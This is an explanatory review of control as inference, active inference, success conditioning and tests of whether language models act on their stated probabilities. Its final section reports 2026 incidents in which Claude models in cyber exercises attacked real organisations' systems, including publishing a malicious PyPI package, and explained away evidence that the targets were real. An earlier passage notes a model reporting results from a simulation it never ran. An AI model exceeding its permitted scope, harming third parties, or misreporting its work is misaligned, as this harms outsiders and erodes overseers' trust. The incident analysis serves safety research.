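Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, give a formula that explains the difference, with one β for the agent's own actions and another for chance. Exact inference sets both to 1, and larger rewards raise both together. Levine's repair leaves the β for actions at 1 and fixes the β for chance at 0, however large the rewards become. A negative β for chance gives the caution of robust control. An agent can reasonably be "optimistic" about its own actions, because it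 can choose the best of them, but not about chance, which it can't control.

Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, avoids the optimality variable. He gives each complete policy a weight of exp(average total reward) and infers which policy to follow. Because he averages before taking the exponential, lucky outcomes get no extra weight. For a single choice like the gamble, this gives the same probabilities as Levine's repair. The two methods can differ if the agent may return to the same state. In one of Tolpin's examples, an agent can end the task for a reward of 1 or take a useless action that may bring it back to where it started. If the action brings it back 90 percent of the time, an agent using Levine's repair takes it on 78 percent of its visits to the starting state, because each return is another chance to collect the bonus for randomness. Tolpin's method gives the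 policy of taking the useless action a probability of 27 percent, however likely a return is.

Optimism about chance can still be useful if the uncertainty is about something the agent can learn. Suppose one slot machine pays 1 every time, and another pays either 0 every time or 2 every time, with equal probability. Exact inference gives the unknown machine a value of 1.43. An agent that will play often is sensible to try it, because one play reveals which kind it is. Playing the original gamble again, by contrast, teaches the agent nothing about the next throw. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) uses control as inference in this way for machines whose payoffs drift over time. The agent can score each machine separately, whereas the optimal solution depends on the state of all of them.

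### Mistaking luck for skill

Some methods assume success without an explicit model of the world. A Decision Transformer learns from records of past play to predict the next action, given the current state and the total reward, or return, that followed. To use it, one specifies a high return and takes the action it predicts.

Suppose the records contain 1,000 rounds of our example, half of them safe and half gambles. The 500 safe rounds each have a return of 1. About 100 of the gambles have a return of 3, and about 400 have a return of 0. If we ask the model for a return of 3, it always gambles, because every round with that return was a gamble, and its average return is 0.6. If we ask for 1, it always plays safe and gets 1. If we ask for 0, it always gambles, as it does when we ask for 3.

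*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that more data does not fix this. Suppose one action always gives a return of 1, and a second gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5 overall. If the records contain both actions equally often, a third of the rounds with a return of 1 come from the second action. A model asked for a return of 1 will therefore choose the second action a third of the time and get an average return of −0.17, even with unlimited data. In the terms used for approximate Bayesian reasoning, this is a systematic departure rather than sampling noise.

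They also prove that such a model can reliably reach the goal it is given exactly when knowing that the goal was reached gives no further information about how the environment responded to the actions. A return of 3 does not meet this condition, because it implies that the gamble succeeded. The condition resembles Levine's repair, which also stops success from changing the probabilities of what happens next.

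Their own method, ESPER, sorts the records into groups that reflect what the agent did but not how lucky it was. ESPER trains a neural network to predict from the group what the environment will do next, and adjusts the groups until they no longer improve the prediction. It then replaces each return with the average for its group. In our example the groups would be the safe rounds, worth 1, and the gambles, worth 0.6, so the agent could no longer be given a target of 3. On a scale where 1 is the best possible average, ESPER scored 0.99 at Connect Four and 0.81 at the puzzle game 2048, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for a Decision Transformer.

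Paster and colleagues point out that the fault had been hard to see on the usual test problems, because most of them involve little or no chance. Many real tasks involve chance, including driving a car and holding a conversation.

### When copying success works

Many developers of language models use a simpler version of the same idea. They let a model attempt a problem many times, keep the attempts that succeeded, and train the model to imitate them. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, worked out what this achieves. If each attempt either succeeds or fails, then in every state

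new probability of an action = old probability × (its success rate / average success rate)

The success rates already reflect luck. An action that succeeds only by luck usually fails, so it gets little credit. Russo proves that exact success conditioning never lowers the probability of success, even when outcomes are random.

Imitating successes helps more when the actions' success rates differ more. Suppose a model uses two actions equally often, and one succeeds 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent. Imitating its successes raises its overall success rate from 50 to 82 percent. In Russo's example, the two actions succeed 50.5 and 49.5 percent of the time, and imitation raises the overall rate from 50 to only 50.005 percent, which is 1 percent of the possible gain. If the model repeated the process with fresh attempts, it would take about 230 rounds to reach the point of choosing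 the better action 99 percent of the time.

In a one-step problem, the relative gain equals the squared ratio of the standard deviation of the success rates to their average. With more steps, this squared ratio is a lower bound on the gain at each state. It also equals a measure of how far the policy moves, so a developer can estimate the improvement by comparing the old and new policies, without running the new one. Russo concludes that the method fails by barely changing the policy, rather than by making reckless changes.

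This is consistent with Paster and colleagues, because Russo compares the new policy with the old one, while they compare it with the return someone asked for. His guarantee also covers only the event that counts as success. In our example, a developer could count any return of at least 1 as a success, or require a return of 3. Requiring 3 doubles the rate of success by that definition from 10 to 20 percent, but the average reward falls from 0.80 to 0.60. Russo warns that such thresholds can speed up improvement but direct it toward the wrong goal.

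| How the agent chooses | Chance of gambling | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average reward | 0% | 1.00 |
| Imitates rounds that paid at least 1 | 17% | 0.93 |
| Levine's repair | 40% | 0.84 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 0.80 |
| Exact inference | 64% | 0.74 |
| Imitates rounds that paid 3 | 100% | 0.60 |

Exact control as inference fits the same pattern. It raises the probability of "success", as defined by its optimality variable, from 0.19 to 0.20, but the agent earns less reward because that probability rises with the average of exp(r) rather than the average of r.

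When a language model writes text on its own, the environment adds no luck, because each new word is simply added to the text so far. Luck enters when the model interacts with something it does not control. Russo notes that records of success then over-represent the situations that good luck led to. A model can imitate the actions in those records, but it "cannot re-create the luck".

### Goals as predictions

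Active inference, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of the brain, goes further and describes goals themselves as probabilities. On this theory, an organism tries to keep its observations close to its predictions, either by changing the predictions, which is perception, or by changing the world, which is action. Someone who "predicts" being warm puts on a coat. A review, *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)*, describes goals as prior beliefs about the outcomes we "expect (hope)" to reach.

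To see whether this makes the agent a wishful thinker, we can give it the same gamble. Its preferences over the three possible payments are proportional to e³, e¹ and e⁰, which makes them 0.84 for receiving 3, 0.11 for receiving 1 and 0.04 for receiving nothing. These look like wildly optimistic beliefs. But the agent also has a second set of probabilities, which says what each action will really lead to and puts a win at 0.2. It scores an action by its expected free energy, where lower is better:

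−(average log preference for the predicted observations) − (expected information gain)

The first part is 2.17 for the safe action and 2.57 for the gamble. The difference of 0.40 equals the difference between their average rewards, 1 and 0.6. Rosas and colleagues show that this holds in general. Turning rewards into log-probabilities in this way changes how we describe the goal but not how the agent ranks its options, so there is no wishful thinking yet.

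The second part can still change the choice. If the agent's model treats the result of the gamble as a hidden fact that it will discover, finding out is worth 0.50. This brings the gamble down to 2.07, and the agent takes it because it values knowing who won, even though it cannot use the knowledge. If all the rewards were doubled, the safe action would be ahead by 0.80 before counting curiosity, and the agent would choose it.

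### Belief, desire or both

The psychologists Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) argue in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* that theories built on prediction alone leave important parts of cognition unexplained, because explaining behaviour normally requires both beliefs and desires.

*Active inference and speech motor control* explains the difficulty in more detail. In some versions of the theory, a prediction can serve as either a belief or a desire, depending on its "precision", the weight it gets relative to the senses. If the weight is low, sensory evidence corrects the prediction, as it should correct a belief. If the weight is high, the prediction changes little and the body moves to make it true. The weight cannot be high and low at once, yet someone reaching for a cup has to track where their hand is while aiming at where it should be. People can also want one outcome while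 expecting another.

Defenders' replies do not fit together well. *Active Inference* (2026) says the theory preserves the distinction, because beliefs are probabilities of hidden states that the agent updates on evidence, while desires are prior preferences over observations. Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, argues that the distinction is unnecessary and builds desire out of a hierarchy of inferences. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, take a middle position, in which the brain gives priority to certain predictions that they call "first priors".

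The first reply works for the agent in our example, which kept its preferences separate from its forecasts. Its preferences also do not behave like beliefs, because an agent that had lost the gamble a hundred times would still give 3 a preference of 0.84. If it revised that number to match experience, it would end up wanting whatever it usually got. This seems to concede the critics' main point, since the theory then needs two kinds of probability with different roles, and one of them is a utility under another name.

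The objection is more serious if the agent also uses its preferences to interpret what it sees. Suppose it has gambled and sees an unclear sign of the result, one that is three times as likely after a loss as after a win. Starting from its forecast of 0.2 for a win, it should now put the probability of a win at 8 percent. Starting from its preferences, which favour a win over a loss by 20 to 1, it would say 87 percent. *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) deliberately models motivated belief in a related way, with an agent that has preferences over its own beliefs and weighs them against a cost for changing those beliefs.

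Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) compare the two approaches in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*. Control as inference adds the goal as an extra variable and leaves the agent's model of the world intact, while active inference puts the goal into the model itself, in their words "contaminating" it. They connect this difference with a wider disagreement about the mind. Control as inference suits the view that perception should first give an accurate picture for planning to use, while active inference suits the view that biased perception helps an organism to act.

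Their contrast is about how the two approaches write down a goal, but an agent is a wishful thinker only if the probabilities it uses to predict the results of its actions depend on what it wants. Control as inference keeps the goal in a separate variable, yet its exact form assigns an 83 percent chance to winning, while active inference can forecast the gamble correctly even though it writes the goal as a probability. Millidge and colleagues recognise this dependence in control as inference, and note that it leads to risk-seeking unless one assumes that the agent affects the world only through its actions.

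### What curiosity adds

Millidge and colleagues also found that active inference rewards an agent for gathering information, while control as inference explores only at random. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) tested how much this difference matters in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*. They compared inference that assumes the preferred outcome, a corrected version that does not assume the agent controls chance, and active inference with its terms for curiosity. The correction comes from *What type of inference is planning?* (2024), which treats planning as a type of inference in its own right.

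In a T-shaped maze with a reward in one arm, a cue off the direct route showed which arm it was. Active inference visited the cue and found the reward in all 200 trials. Assuming success and the version corrected for optimism both ignored the cue and found the reward about half the time. In a harder task, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal while seeing only the squares around it. Assuming success solved it in 4 of 100 trials, and the corrected version and active inference each solved it in 89. Correcting the optimism was therefore enough when the agent would come across the information on its way, but not when it had to make a detour.

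Optimistic inference, which assumes success, sometimes led to cautious behavior. In a third maze, the agent could pursue an uncertain reward of 1 or take a safe exit worth 0.33, and with optimistic inference it took the safe exit every time. With active inference, it looked at the cue first and always earned 1. A standard form of active inference, which scores fixed sequences of actions, looked at the cue in only 66 percent of trials. This method undervalues looking because a fixed sequence cannot include "go left or right depending on what the cue shows".

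Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, are less favourable to curiosity. They measure regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with one that knew from the start how the world works. A good learner's regret grows more and more slowly, but Kandemir and Çelikok prove that on some problems the regret of both standard active inference and control as inference keeps growing in proportion to the number of attempts.

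Active inference goes wrong partly because the agent's incentive to explore shrinks too quickly. After 100 tries of an action, the information gained from one more try has fallen to roughly a hundredth of its original level, but the likely error in the agent's estimate has fallen only to about a tenth. The agent can therefore abandon the best action after a few unlucky results. Taking the square root of the information gain solves this problem by making the two shrink at the same rate. An agent that is still learning what its observations mean may also prefer a worse action because it produces more varied observations, much as our agent gambled to find out who had won.

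When the goal stays the same, even the corrected version has no better guarantee than a leading method that explores according to its uncertainty about *rewards*. The corrected version has the better guarantee if an opponent can choose each new goal after seeing what the agent has learned. The reward-based method's uncertainty estimates are accurate for any goal fixed in advance, but not for a goal that the opponent picks after seeing the same data. Against such an opponent, its regret can grow almost in proportion to the number of attempts. The information gain that Kandemir and Çelikok use does not depend on the goal, so the corrected agent's allowance for uncertainty holds for every possible goal at once.

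## Whether language models act on the probabilities they state

An engineer can read the probability of winning from a planning program's variables. A language model has no variable with that label, but it will state a probability when asked. The probability it states may differ from the one that guides its actions. Researchers have recently tested whether language models update their stated probabilities as Bayes' rule requires, and whether the models' choices are consistent with those probabilities.

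### Updating on new evidence

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tests how models update probabilities, using fictional proteins so that the models cannot rely on remembered facts. A model reads a description of eight classes of protein, the starting probability of each, and how a protein's attributes affect the results of six kinds of experiment. It then chooses experiments one at a time and states new probabilities after each result. The description determines the correct probabilities exactly.

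By the end, models that had to answer immediately gave the true class at least 30 percentage points less probability, on average, than a Bayesian program did. When the newer models could reason by writing out intermediate steps before answering, their probabilities were nearly exact, and one of them, Gemma 4 31B, did as well as the Bayesian program. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes.

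In a harder version, no formula gives the answer, so a Bayesian has to approximate it by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, identified the need for simulation but could not run one. It either made crude approximations or reported results from a simulation it had not run. When Filbry and colleagues let it run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian program. Most of its errors therefore came from a lack of computation, unlike those of a person who always ignores the base rate.

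A model that updates well within one conversation may still contradict itself in another. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.6 to an event and 0.5 to the event not happening. If it paid 0.6 and 0.5 for two tickets, one on each outcome, and the winning ticket returned 1, it would spend 1.1 and always get back 1. When Filbry and colleagues asked related questions about future events in separate conversations, they found inconsistencies of this kind more than half the time for almost every model and rule of probability. Within a single conversation, the rate fell to 10 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. A model can apparently keep its probabilities consistent when they are all in the same conversation, but it does not draw on one fixed set across conversations.

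Researchers can also test updating without knowing the correct answer. A Bayesian's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities it might hold after seeing new evidence, weighted by how likely each is. Statisticians call this the martingale property. At the frozen lake, the agent starts with a probability of 0.5 that the ice will hold. It has a 37.5 percent chance of finding footprints, which would raise this to 0.8, and a 62.5 percent chance of finding none, which would lower it to 0.32. The weighted average is 0.375 × 0.8 + 0.625 × 0.32 = 0.5, the same as the starting probability.

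Older models often violated the martingale property, which requires that a current belief not predict the direction in which it will change. In 2024 Fabian Falck and colleagues found violations in simple artificial tasks and concluded that language models are not Bayesian in general. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested models including GPT-4o and Llama 4 to see whether their starting beliefs predicted how those beliefs would change as they reasoned. In 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions, models tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. On questions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, a model that started at 0.8 moved up by about 0.05 more per step than one that started at 0.3. Larger violations were associated with less accurate forecasts. The beliefs were another model's ratings of the tested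 models' reasoning, not probabilities the tested models had stated themselves.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times while it could see its earlier answers. Those answers contain no new evidence, so the model's probabilities should stay the same on average. The probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list with a few answers from separate conversations removed most of the drift.

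### Bayesian teaching

Developers can also train a model to update better. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that language models without special training often default to simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, 2025) addresses this by training a model to imitate a Bayesian program. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights to a user and then learns which one the user wanted. It is not told the user's preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time.

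*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compares a model trained on a Bayesian program's recommendations with one trained on the flights that users really wanted. The first agreed with the program's recommendation 84 percent of the time, and the second 69 percent. The original model, Gemma 2 9B, agreed with it about a third of the time, close to the rate expected from guessing.

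The correct answers make worse training data than the Bayesian program's guesses, even though the guesses are sometimes wrong. This is probably because the correct answers depend on information nobody could have inferred yet. Suppose the evidence after one round supports a probability of 0.7 that the user wants the cheap flight. In 30 percent of such cases, a model trained on the correct answers learns to recommend something else. The Bayesian program recommends the cheap flight every time, so a model trained on its guesses can learn the right response from fewer examples.

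Tsvilodub and colleagues also trained simple statistical tools, called probes, to estimate a model's beliefs about the user's preferences from its internal activity. They then calculated which flight would be best given those beliefs. The model with Bayesian training made recommendations about as good as its beliefs allowed. The model trained on true answers made recommendations that did not use all the information in its beliefs. When Tsvilodub and colleagues transferred beliefs from the first model to the second, the second model's recommendations improved but remained worse than the first model's. Bayesian training therefore seems to improve both the beliefs and how the model uses them. The evidence that the beliefs cause the recommendations is only partial, though, because no single layer or word position in the network carried the effect.

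### Bad beliefs and bad use of beliefs

In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure the two kinds of failure separately, using only a model's answers. They tell the model the loss from each mistake and ask for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another.

Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.4 that a patient is ill. Missing an illness carries a loss of 7, and treating a healthy patient carries a loss of 3. Treating has an expected loss of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and not treating has one of 0.4 × 7 = 2.8, so treating is better. At a probability of 0.2, not treating would be better. If a model states 0.2 and does not treat, its expected loss is 1.0 higher than if it had treated, and the whole increase comes from its belief. If it states 0.2 but treats the patient anyway, there is no increase overall.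 Sun and colleagues would record this as a loss of 1.0 from the belief and a gain of 1.0 from departing from it. Such a gain suggests that the decision used a better probability than the one the model stated.

In the main test, models had to estimate a probability from a table of past cases. With at most one feature to consider, GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort made no errors that led to losses, and neither did Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort. With five features, the losses came mostly from the models' beliefs. Some of these losses depend on what counts as the right answer, because the table doesn't show which statistical rule produced it, and the losses were smaller under another reasonable rule.

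Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 lost more by failing to act on its probabilities, even in the easiest cases. When Sun and colleagues gave it the probability, it chose the wrong action 10 to 13 percent of the time. With medium reasoning, it reliably chose the right one.

Sun and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on medical, weather and artificial data. Rewarding accurate probabilities improved the probabilities it stated but helped its decisions in separate conversations much less. Rewarding good decisions improved its decisions but left its stated probabilities almost as inaccurate as before. A model can therefore learn to make good decisions without being able to state the probabilities that would justify them.

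### Testing stated probabilities when utility is unknown

Outside such experiments, an observer rarely knows how bad a model considers each mistake. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces two tests that do not require this knowledge.

Suppose a model states a probability of 0.3 for each of 100 patients, 30 of whom turn out to be ill. In separate conversations, it diagnoses 40 of the 100 as ill. If 0.3 sums up everything the model can tell about each patient's illness, its choice of these 40 should be unrelated to who is really ill. About 12 of them should be ill, the same 30 percent as in the whole group. If 20 of the 40 are ill, compared with 10 of the other 60, then the model's decisions used information that its stated probability left out. The condition for passing is

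Pr(action | stated probability, outcome) = Pr(action | stated probability)

The model's utilities affect how many patients it diagnoses. If they penalize a missed illness much more than a false alarm, it might diagnose 90 of the 100, and in the opposite case only 5. But if its utilities depend only on what it does and whether the patient is ill, both they and the probability are the same for all 100 patients, leaving nothing that could make it diagnose ill patients more often than healthy ones. The model can still pass the test if it chooses partly at random or if the 0.3 is inaccurate. For example, if 60 of the 100 patients were ill, it would pass as long as the proportion was the same among those it diagnosed and those it did not.

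The test must assume that utility does not depend on the evidence. Suppose ill patients often have a heart murmur, and the model mostly diagnoses patients with murmurs. The natural explanation is that a murmur raises the model's probability of illness above 0.3. But the model could instead assign a probability of 0.3 to every patient and a higher utility to diagnosing those with murmurs. If the test allowed utilities of this kind, they could explain any choices, and no model could fail. Similarly, any reward function can fit any behaviour given a suitable planner. Yamin and colleagues accept that observation can't rule out such utilities, and choose to count whatever makes the model's decisions track the illness as part of its beliefs.

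An agent can pass this test even if its utility depends on the outcome. Mr Smith, the surgeon who would value money less if his wife died, would pass if he stated his real probability, because his bets would add no information about how the operation will go beyond that probability.

The second test checks whether the model's choices shift towards actions that are better for ill patients as the stated probability of illness rises. If the only choices were "ill" and "not ill", the model should not choose "ill" less often at 0.6 than at 0.3. But the models could also decline to make a diagnosis, and it is not obvious where declining belongs in the order. Yamin and colleagues therefore search for a weight for each action, from 0 to 1, that makes the average weight of the model's choices rise with the stated probability. For example, a model might answer "not ill" 80 percent of the time and decline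 20 percent of the time for the patients with the lowest stated probabilities. For the next group, it might answer "not ill" 50 percent of the time, decline 40 percent and answer "ill" 10 percent. With weights of 0 for "not ill", 0.5 for declining and 1 for "ill", the average rises from 0.10 to 0.30. If the average falls at some point for every choice of weights, no utility function of the permitted kind can reconcile the choices with the stated probabilities.

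#### Four medical settings

Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. They used real patient data for the first two and a paediatric expert's statistical models for the others. They gave each model 200 cases per setting and repeated each case five times.

All 16 combinations of model and setting failed the first test. To measure how badly, Yamin and colleagues predicted who was ill, first from the stated probability alone and then from both the stated probability and the model's action. The table shows how much adding the action reduced the average squared error of the predictions. In the example with 100 patients, the reduction would be 13 percent.

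| Model | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 10% | 7% | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22% | −3% | 2% | 0% | 5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15% | 11% | 5% | 30% | 15% |

The stated probabilities therefore contained most of the information the stronger models used, except on heart disease. The negative figure means adding the action made predictions slightly worse on new data.

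The models did better on the second test. In nine of the 16 combinations, the choices clearly moved in the right order throughout. In six, they were consistent with no change between some groups, and in one, Llama 4 Scout on fever, they clearly moved in the wrong direction.

A model can fail the first test without concealing what it knows. It might estimate probabilities between 0.2 and 0.4 for different patients and round them all to 0.3. It might also reason differently in the conversation where it states the probability than in the one where it makes the diagnosis.

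Passing both tests does not prove honesty either, as Yamin and colleagues point out. A consistent distortion of the probabilities would again look like an unusual utility function. Suppose a model always states the square of its real probability, so that it says 0.25 when its real probability is 0.5. The real number can be worked out from the stated one, so the action adds no information, and squaring keeps the probabilities in the same order. If the model diagnoses illness whenever its real probability is above 0.5, it does so whenever it states more than 0.25. An observer will conclude that it treats a missed illness as three times as bad as a false alarm, when it treats them as equally bad.

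### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat the stated probability as one noisy sign of a hidden degree of belief, z. If a model has such a belief, z should predict all its answers about a case.

They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains. The models judged whether patients had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. For each case, a model answered 16 questions. Three asked in different formats how likely the event was, and the other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

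For each kind of decision, Smolin and Wilder assume that

log odds of acting = b × (log odds of z − log odds of the threshold)

The threshold is the degree of belief at which the model acts half the time, and b measures how sharply its behaviour changes there. With a threshold of 0.2 and a b of 3, a model would screen 83 percent of the time when z is 0.3 and 8 percent of the time when z is 0.1. The threshold and b may differ between questions but not between cases, so only z can account for differences in how the model treats different patients.

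Smolin and Wilder estimated a hidden number, z, from a model's three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the model's 13 decisions. They also estimated z from the decisions and used it to predict the answers about likelihood. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked two cases with different answers correctly 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and explained 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the answers. Accuracy generally rose with capability and was much lower for less capable models. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions.

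A single stated probability was also a good measure of z. For the best models, it had over 90 percent of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers combined. This supports asking capable models for their probabilities, at least for questions as simple as these.

#### The same decision in different words

Twelve of the 13 decisions came in three equivalent versions. For example, one version gave the rule to screen a patient if the probability of kidney disease is at least 20 percent. Another described missing a case as four times as bad as screening a healthy person, and a third offered a bet that wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. An agent that cares only about the average result should use the same 20 percent threshold in all three.

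Of the three models whose results Smolin and Wilder show, the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, came close to the correct threshold in all three versions. The thresholds of the weaker two, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B, varied between versions, and models often accepted a bet only at a higher probability. This could be a dislike of risk, which belongs to utility, rather than a change in belief. The weaker models' decisions still tended to rise with z, so they seem to have had some degree of belief without converting it reliably into a probability.

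The most capable models were consistent enough for Smolin and Wilder to predict their decisions in a domain and a version they had not used to fit the formula. These predictions explained roughly 60 to 80 percent of the variation. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate.

#### Beliefs that change during reasoning

Smolin and Wilder tested whether a model's belief about a case stays the same across conversations. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case five times, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning, and the rest arose even when the reasoning was the same. A model given the same evidence in two conversations could therefore reach different beliefs by chance.

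Answers that came after the same reasoning also generally predicted each other better than answers that came after different reasoning. To learn why a model made a decision, it is therefore better to ask in the same conversation, because an answer from a new one may describe a somewhat different belief.

The hidden number z predicts behaviour as a belief should, which is all that the definition of goal-directed behaviour requires. It need not be a belief in any deeper sense. A sceptic could say that z measures how alarming a case looks to the model, and Smolin and Wilder accept that their predictions do not settle the matter.

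### Rational choices based on overconfident estimates

A model can act on its stated probabilities and still do badly because those probabilities are wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) describes an experiment in which models were offered a series of nine contracts to write computer programs. Before deciding on each contract, the model stated its chance of success. It earned $1 if it accepted and succeeded, and lost $1 if it accepted and failed. The study used tasks chosen so that each model could do about half of them. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the contracts it could complete would earn $0.50 per offer.

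The models chose roughly as expected utility theory recommends, given their stated chances of success, but those chances were too high. Even after seeing itself fail about half the time, every model still predicted, on average, that it would succeed more than half the time. GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates and still earned about nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts and earned more, although its stated chances fell only slightly and it became no better at telling which tasks it could do.

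Barkan and colleagues interpret this as aversion to risk. On this reading, if a model accepts a contract only when it states a chance of at least 80 percent, losing $1 matters four times as much to it as gaining $1. But a model would make the same choices if its real estimates had become more modest while its stated ones stayed high. Barkan and colleagues inferred each model's utilities from its choices and stated chances, so a good fit does not show which explanation is right.

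Experience did not reliably reduce the overconfidence either. In another experiment, ten models estimated their chance of success after each step of multi-step programming tasks. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they progressed, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The newest models in the study date from late 2025, and current ones may judge their own chances more accurately.

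A coherent belief can also be wrong because of what the agent wants. If the wishful thinker at the frozen lake faced the same payoffs at many lakes and stated its beliefs honestly, its probability would always rise with the evidence. It would therefore pass both of Yamin and colleagues' tests. Changing the payoffs would still reveal the bias, because its stated probability would change even when the evidence stayed the same.

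Smolin and Wilder's bets come close to this test because the prize for a correct bet ranged from 2 to 19 points. A model that became more convinced of an illness when it stood to win more would accept bets with larger prizes at a lower z than the odds justify. GPT-5.6 Terra stayed close to the correct thresholds, which is some evidence against such wishful thinking. But points in an imaginary bet probably tempt a model less than the chance to complete a task it is working on, and that stronger temptation could distort both its beliefs and the probabilities it states.

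## Biased reasoning in the Claude security incidents of 2026

In 2026, several of Anthropic's Claude models faced a temptation of this kind. Testers had given them exercises that involved breaking into a fictional company's computers and retrieving a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them, and they used it to get into the systems of real organisations. Because they had a task to finish, it was convenient for them to think that nothing they encountered was real.

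Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's system after its assigned target shut down. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one.

### From a false belief to a biased one

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) attributed the incidents to a false belief. It said the models had concluded, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations, and that the incidents were therefore closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. The research model's behaviour seemed to support this view, because it stopped its attack once it recognised that the target was a real company.

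A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named motivated reasoning, which is reasoning towards a conclusion one would like to reach, as a likely cause. The full analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published on 9 September 2026, attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and to recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also regretted making strong claims in July about what the models believed, based mainly on what the models said they believed.

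A false belief can arise without an updating error. An exact Bayesian told there was no internet access would also have started out thinking that the systems were simulated. Biased reasoning is an updating error, and it is wishful thinking if the aim of finishing the task causes it.

### How the models read the evidence

To look for such an error, Anthropic showed separate instances of Mythos 5 the outputs it had received during the incident, one at a time and without anything that came before them. These instances read 79 percent of the outputs as signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled about 1 percent that way, described 72 percent as part of the simulation, and ignored the question for the other 27 percent. Even among the outputs on which it took a position, it called fewer than 2 percent real.

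The separate instances had not read the instruction that there was no internet access, though, and that instruction was a good reason to doubt that the systems were real. Suppose it justified odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and that each output was four times as likely from a real system as from a simulated one. After one output the odds would still be 250 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and it would be reasonable to keep talking about one. After five independent outputs the odds would be about even, and after ten, about 1,000 to 1 in favour of a real system. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions. The outputs were not independent, since a perfect replica of the internet would have produced all of them, but such a replica was very unlikely to begin with. The instruction can therefore explain why Mythos 5 expected a simulation early on, but not why it still expected one after hundreds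 of outputs.

Training could also have taught the model to expect simulations, because many of its training tasks took place in them. But the separate instances had the same training and mostly recognised the real outputs as real. If training is the cause, the expectation it created must appear mainly in the middle of a long task.

Researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had decided to publish the package, about 88 percent of its answers acknowledged that they might. That share fell to about 15 percent by action 250 and close to zero when the package went online, then recovered to about 30 percent. The model had been gathering evidence that the internet was real for most of this time, so Bayesian updating should have made it more likely to acknowledge possible real effects.

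The research model took the question more seriously, writing about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning while it tested whether the internet was real. It concluded that it was inside a complete replica. Separate instances read 66 percent of the evidence from this period as signs of a real system. The model itself had read 31 percent that way, 38 percent as signs of a simulation and 24 percent as ambiguous. When researchers replayed the period, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75 percent of the time.

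It was also more willing to admit its bias. When a questioner said that it had explained away signs that the situation was real and asked whether this was biased, it always agreed at least partly, and it changed its conclusion in 28 percent of its answers. But the question was leading, so these admissions are weaker evidence than the comparison between 66 and 31 percent.

### What changed their actions

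Anthropic then used resampling to find out what the models' actions depended on. Researchers restarted a transcript many times from a chosen point, often after editing it, and recorded what the model did next.

One of these points came just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. In about 11 percent of repetitions with the preceding output unedited, it said that the target might be real. That rose to 88 percent when the output was edited to include stronger signs of a real system, but the model took actions outside the exercise about 45 percent of the time in both cases. The stronger signs also made little difference to its actions at an earlier point, but it was only exploring then, so even a careful agent might have continued.

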